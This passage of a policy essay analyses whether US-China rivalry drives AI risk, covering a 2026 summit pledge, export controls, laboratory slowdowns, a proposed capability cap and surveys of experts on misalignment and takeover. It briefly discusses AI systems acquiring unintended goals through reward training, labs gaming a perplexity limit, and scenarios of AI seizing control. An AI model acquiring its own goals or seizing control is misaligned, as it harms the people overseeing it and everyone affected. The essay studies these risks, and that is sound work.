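The most definite result from Shenzhen concerned weapons. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the new pledge would work. And in one version of Critch's Flash War, human involvement doesn't prevent the disaster.

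Trump also told NBC that he and Xi wanted at least "minimum guardrails" for AI. He admitted that they hadn't discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent said that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition". He meant this as reassurance that the pledge would last, but it also suggests why the leaders could make it. Keeping people in charge of major attacks doesn't require either country to develop AI more slowly. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes a consultant who thought the governments might start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to build trust for harder ones. That could work, although a farm trade agreement wouldn't give either country practice at checking the other's data centres.

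### Competition continued

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in other countries' data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

These export controls can slow a rival without its consent, so they could allow more time for alignment work if the leader used the extra time carefully. They also make some agreements harder to reach. An agreement based on counting chips would require China to declare its large data centres, including any capacity it rents abroad. If Chinese officials expect Washington to use that list to write the next round of restrictions, they have good reason not to provide it. An agreement would probably also have to settle what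 happens to the controls.

American officials were talking about winning long before the Trump-Xi summit. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The comparison is awkward because the original Manhattan Project was racing a rival that turned out to be far behind. In September 2026, Trump told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need to slow AI development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

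Trump also gave the rivalry as a reason to refuse precautions. At the September summit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November he said he wouldn't allow strong regulation meant to hold AI back. The rivalry view predicts this, but he might have opposed regulation anyway. American companies find the argument convenient. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Paraná, 2026) points out that OpenAI has invoked competition with China when asking for infrastructure and favourable policies.

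All this could easily look like two frightened governments that can't trust each other. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, gave ABC News roughly that description. She said both want to avoid a catastrophe but have also stressed AI's value in global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to "take aggressive action together".

But perhaps neither government fears losing control of AI enough to hold back from racing. If Washington feared it and doubted only whether Beijing would keep a promise, it should be asking for inspections, which Bessent didn't include among his stated aims for the dialogue. With the payoffs used earlier, a government that put the chance of losing control at only 2% would race even against a rival it trusted completely.

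The two explanations have different remedies. Better verification would help governments that fear AI but distrust each other, but it wouldn't help with a government that doesn't believe in the danger. Trump's remarks fit the second explanation better. If it is right, the record so far isn't much evidence against the idea that shared fear makes agreement easy, because the governments may not yet share the fear.

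### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The chip restrictions and the talk of winning are based on the assumption that China is trying to build advanced AI first. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign of this. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress", and attributes this to constraints on the industry and the Chinese government's priorities.

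If Chinese laboratories are pursuing other goals mainly because they lack chips, they might join a race to superintelligence as soon as they got enough, but better chips might change little if the government has other priorities. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, as China tried to develop its own. That suggests Beijing cares more about independence than about getting the most computing power right away, though a country preparing for a long race might make the same choice.

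Chinese leaders' statements don't settle the question. Xi said in Washington that the development of AI should always be "under human control", and Caixin reported that he made the same point to Trump in Shenzhen. The Communist Party's theory journal has warned that AI could threaten human survival. China's foreign ministry says it wants to keep talking to the United States and to put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Each of these positions would also suit a country that is behind, which has reason to favour rules that slow the leader and a forum where the leader has only one vote among many.

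If China isn't racing, an agreement to refrain should be easier. A state that would gain only 20 points by winning, instead of the 100 in earlier examples, and would lose 900 if anyone lost control, does better to hold back once the risk of losing control is above about 2%. But the United States would still have to believe that China had so little interest in winning. If it wrongly thought China was racing, it could race against nobody, much as it rushed to build missiles in the 1950s to close a gap that didn't exist.

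American restrictions could also help create the rival Washington fears. Paraná, writing in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, argues that they encourage China to become self-reliant, and that Chinese advances then persuade Washington to restrict more and move faster. This could happen even if neither government wanted a race. The magazine has an interest in blaming export controls, but the mechanism is plausible, and China's push to make its own chips is consistent with it. That push doesn't show that China is aiming for superintelligence, though, because it would want its own chips for telephones, factories and weapons anyway.

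### What have the laboratories done?

The laboratories have gone further than the governments. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman also slowed OpenAI's development. Altman wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Amodei was more worried about falling behind and warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

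So each prediction is partly right about the laboratories. Two fierce competitors slowed down at about the same time, without a treaty, because they feared a disaster. But Amodei's warning suggests that he would find the slowdown harder to sustain if a Chinese laboratory got close.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more formal arrangement, in which laboratories would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

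This is close to an agreement to refrain, with companies in place of states. It would need a way to tell when a model had reached a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure about what comes next as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options.

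Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to work with OpenAI and published Anthropic's perplexity figures, which was notably open for a company that had recently redacted much of METR's evidence about its progress. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

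That last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out long projects without making it much better at predicting text. A laboratory close to the limit could therefore keep improving its systems by relying more on rewards, and reward training is one way that systems acquire goals their developers didn't intend. A badly chosen limit could make AI less safe even if every laboratory obeyed it.

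The disagreement is about how to measure progress, though, and Kaplan didn't reject the idea of pacing it. States that wanted to limit AI's capabilities would face the same difficulty, and each would also suspect the others of proposing whatever measure suited them best.

#### The antitrust suit

American antitrust law may be another obstacle. On 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

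The subscribers' complaint has some basis, because antitrust law exists to stop companies from agreeing to give their customers less, and a joint slowdown might look like that to a subscriber. Even without a ruling, the lawsuit could make executives more careful about what they say to each other. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts it consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

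This obstacle would exist even if China had no AI industry. The US government could remove it by granting a waiver, or by requiring every company to slow down, which would make an agreement among them unnecessary. Either would be much simpler than a treaty with China.

### Do only a few people need to agree?

The slowdowns in September make a question Katja Grace asked in April 2026 more interesting. Grace asked what would happen if four worried racers, Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's leader Demis Hassabis, talked and decided that they all wanted to pause. Would they really fail to win over the other people they needed, or to work out how to police the pause? The leader of China would have to agree too, but Grace thinks he can probably be reasoned with and that the four probably have something he wants. Grace suspects that they aren't trying very hard, given that they are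 rich, powerful and clever, and that one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances.

Laboratory heads don't seem to be held back by a lack of access to powerful people. During Xi's visit in September, Altman and Musk attended a state dinner at the White House. That week, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also briefed the United Nations Security Council on the risks of AI.

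One objection is that a pause would need many more people to agree than Grace's list suggests. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta and several Chinese laboratories could carry on without the others. A pause by the leaders would also let companies further behind catch up, so more people would have to agree the longer it lasted. If each person independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that everyone would agree would be about 33% with five people and under 4% with 15.

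But people wouldn't decide independently. If the race is a trust dilemma, each of them has much more reason to pause when the others do. If each of the 15 were 98% likely to agree once sure of the others, the chance of all of them agreeing would be about 74%. The number of people therefore matters less than whether each can be confident that the others will agree, and a few prominent people could make a large difference by committing first.

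The four may also want different things. A person can say that AI is dangerous and still not want to stop, even if everyone else would. Amodei thinks it essential for democracies to stay ahead, so he might accept a pause only on terms that kept China behind. Someone else might agree that the race is dangerous but think the world is safest if their own company wins it. Grace's argument works best if the four would prefer a mutual pause, but none of them has had to prove that they would.

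The most serious objection concerns the two presidents. Company executives can slow their own laboratories, but they can't lift export controls, send inspectors to China or promise that the American government won't start a programme of its own. Trump isn't on Grace's list, and he has said that he won't allow strong regulation. Xi might reasonably ask what China would get in return for agreeing to stay several months behind, and only Washington could offer him chips or a say in how the leading systems are used. Grace could fairly answer that the executives seem well placed to persuade Trump, since they dine at the White House and he often repeats their arguments about beating China, though they would now have to argue the opposite.

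## How much of the total risk does rivalry account for?

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would be hard to get, so it matters how much risk it would remove. Suppose that somebody is going to build superintelligence. Let f be the chance that alignment fails, and let h be the chance that rivalry causes a disaster even though alignment has succeeded. The total risk is then

f + (1 − f)h.

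Rivalry can raise f, because racing leaves less time and care for alignment, and it can raise h, because states can use obedient systems to fight or dominate each other. Rivalry's contribution is the total risk in a race minus the total risk without one. The formula leaves out wars that start before anyone builds superintelligence, and disasters that don't require rival states, such as a coup by a company's executives.

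### Two invented cases

In an invented moderate case, alignment fails 50% of the time if states race and 30% if they don't. In an invented pessimistic case, it fails 98% of the time if they race and 95% if they don't. In both cases, when alignment succeeds, rivalry still ruins the outcome 20% of the time if states race and 2% if they don't.

| | Alignment fails | Rivalry ruins a success | Total risk |
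|---|---|---|---|
| **Moderate**, with a race | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| **Moderate**, without a race | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| **Pessimistic**, with a race | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| **Pessimistic**, without a race | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Ending the race removes about 29 percentage points of risk in the moderate case, which is nearly half the total. In the pessimistic case it removes about 3 points, because alignment rarely succeeds. When alignment does succeed, rivalry is just as dangerous as in the moderate case.

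In the pessimistic case, ending the race triples the chance of avoiding disaster, from 1.6% to 4.9%, but it still prevents a disaster only about one time in 30, compared with two times in seven in the moderate case.

If alignment were easy, rivalry would account for most of the total risk. Suppose alignment failed only 5% of the time in a race and 3% without one. Ending the race would then cut the total risk from 24% to about 5%, so rivalry would account for about four-fifths of the original 24%.

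The result for the moderate case depends mainly on how much racing harms alignment. If alignment failed half the time whether or not states raced, ending the race would cut the total risk only from 60% to 51%. Nobody has measured this effect, and people who agree on everything else could reasonably disagree about it.

### Why the shares don't add up

The shares of the risk that come from alignment and from rivalry need not add up to 100%. In the moderate case, ending the race would remove about 48% of the risk. Solving alignment while the race continued would cut the total risk from 60% to 20%, a reduction of about 67%, so the two shares add up to about 115%.

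This happens because some disasters need both causes. If a car skids because the driver took an icy bend too fast, either a slower driver or a gritted road would have prevented the accident, so all of it could be blamed on the speed or on the ice. In the moderate case, 20 of the 50 points of alignment failure similarly occur only because alignment is hard and states are also racing.

Shares can also add up to less than 100%. In the pessimistic case, ending the race removes about 3% of the risk and solving alignment removes about 80%. The total falls short mainly because one cause can do the damage when the other doesn't. For example, some worlds that avoid an alignment failure are then ruined by rivalry.

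The order in which people remove the two causes therefore changes how much each seems to matter:

| Risk removed by ending the race | Moderate case | Pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| While alignment is unsolved | 29 points | 3 points |
| After someone has solved alignment | 18 points | 18 points |

A pessimist would consider rivalry a small part of the risk now, but nearly all of the remaining risk if alignment were solved. Rivalry might then account for more than 18 points, because solving alignment could make states more willing to race.

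A government considering an agreement to refrain should use the figures for unsolved alignment, because that is when the agreement would apply. Averaging the two orders, as Gan did when estimating how much the prize for winning contributes to a race between companies, would attribute about 39% of the risk to rivalry in the moderate case and 11% in the pessimistic one, but that average doesn't match any situation in which a government could act.

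*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests a way to set priorities without calculating each factor's share of the total risk. Other things being equal, a factor that contributes to several kinds of disaster deserves more attention than one that contributes to only one. By that rule, rivalry deserves a lot of attention because it can raise both f and h. The paper gives rough risk estimates for great-power escalation and terrorism, but treats the links between smaller wars and loss of control as too speculative to estimate even roughly. The effect of racing on alignment may be nearly as hard to estimate.

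### Why do pessimists want a treaty?

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence, even though they are about as pessimistic about alignment as anyone and, going by the two cases, the most pessimistic people should care least about rivalry. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they advise world leaders to settle whether to rush ahead before discussing what to do with a safely built superintelligence. They say they "would love to have" the problem of choosing whose values it should have. They think countries can agree on a ban without solving that problem, and that arguing about it now could wreck the negotiations.

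Their position is consistent, because a ban would do much more than end a race. In the pessimistic case, states that aren't racing still build superintelligence, but more carefully, and care doesn't help much when nobody has a working alignment method. A ban would stop them from building it until someone had such a method.

Suppose every decade of research cut the chance of failure by a quarter. A two-year delay would lower it from 95% to about 90%, but a thirty-year halt would lower it to about 40%. If states then built superintelligence without racing, the total risk would be about 41%, compared with 98% in a race. So a pessimist can want a treaty more than anything else, even while thinking that it hardly matters who wins and that a short slowdown would achieve little. Even a 6% chance of such a halt would reduce the risk as much as a guaranteed move to a more careful pace.

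If rivalry is what prevents the halt, it accounts for 57 of the 98 points of risk instead of 3. That is probably too many, because even without rivalry, companies in one country might refuse to stop, or governments might not believe in the danger.

The gain also depends on how useful the extra years would be. A halt would keep researchers from testing their methods on the most capable systems, where they might learn the most. If each decade cut the chance of failure by only 5%, a thirty-year halt would leave the total risk at about 82%. The halt would also have to last, and if it had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only about a 40% chance of lasting thirty years.

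People with more moderate estimates of the risk also have reason to want a halt. In the moderate case, a halt would cut the total risk from 60% to about 14% with the faster rate of progress. Roussel and colleagues describe an October 2025 statement that called for prohibiting superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support. One signatory was Geoffrey Hinton, whose published estimates of the danger are far below Yudkowsky's.

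The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, objected that a halt by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. It noted that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment. This is a fair objection to stopping alone, but also a reason to want a treaty that binds Chinese companies.

### What do surveys show?

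No survey has measured f and h directly, but several have asked experts which dangers they expect or worry about.

The newest survey, IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), covers national security practitioners in the United States rather than AI researchers. It ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. Misuse by adversaries ranked first among threats to national security, and 72% of respondents put it in their top three. This might be expected from people whose job is to watch adversaries.

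For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause one before 2100 at 10% if AI progressed rapidly and 2% if it progressed slowly. With rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI. Experts who gave AI a larger share argued that it was becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while those who gave it a smaller share counted the other dangers separately. Some of their disagreement may therefore be about whether to attribute the same disasters to AI or to other dangers.

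The institute also asked about smaller disasters, which kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected these to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. This ranking may not hold for superintelligence, since accidents that could kill billions needn't be of the same kinds as those that kill 50 people.

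*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports answers from 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in 2026. In February, before the meeting, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. 73% wanted more effort to go into preventing takeovers by people using AI. The group leaned slightly towards less effort on preventing takeovers by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected AGI later. Only 15% put technical safety research among their priorities for significantly more resources, and it ranked below relations between China and the United States.

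The respondents might have given these answers because they thought misalignment already got enough attention, not because they thought it was the smaller danger. One critic also pointed out that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them essays that promoted work on human takeover. The two dangers are also hard to separate. Another respondent said that competition between companies and countries would lead to superintelligence, which people would then be unable to control.

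Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's answers and could revise their own. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, meaning, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Here are the averages for the risks that bear most on rivalry and alignment:

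| Source of harm | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The differences in the first column are too small to rank these risks. The uncertainty range is 12% to about 22% for competitive dynamics, and 15% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks. Each expert also rated only the risks they knew about, so the group of experts differs from row to row. And the $100 billion threshold is low compared with the harm from losing control of a superintelligence.

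The categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers, or states, more likely to release unsafe systems. If a laboratory lost control of an AI because it was hurrying to beat a rival, the disaster would fit both that category and the one for AI pursuing its own goals, so adding the rows would count it twice.

The other surveys from 2025 were broader. In the autumn, 40% of the strategists surveyed for the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026) expected another world war within ten years. Such a war might have nothing to do with superintelligence, so most of that danger belongs outside the formula. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries. When asked what worried them most about AI, most named something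 other than an existential threat. A researcher could give that answer and still think extinction was fairly likely, because people often worry most about harm they can already see.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) ran the oldest of these surveys, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which also compared misalignment, war and misuse most directly. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely it was to have happened in each of six ways. Three involved misalignment: one AI quickly taking over the world, several AIs seizing influence, and AIs gradually displacing people by pursuing goals that were easy to measure. The others were a war that AI had made worse, deliberate misuse outside such a war, and anything else.

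The median estimate for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. When Clarke and colleagues added up each respondent's answers for the three misalignment scenarios, the median total was 50%. But for every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, and median confidence was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

A commenter used these figures to estimate that work on cooperation was about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke doubted that anyone could draw such a conclusion, partly because some kinds of cooperation would probably make both misalignment and war less likely. The commenter replied that uncertain figures were still worth using if nobody had better ones.

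Clarke's point changes the answer considerably. If war is the only catastrophe attributed to rivalry, rivalry accounts for roughly 10% of the total risk. If racing also contributed to two-fifths of the misalignment catastrophes, as in the moderate case, rivalry played a part in about 30% of the total. We can't tell from the survey which figure is closer, because the researchers estimated how the catastrophe had happened, not whether it would have happened without a race.
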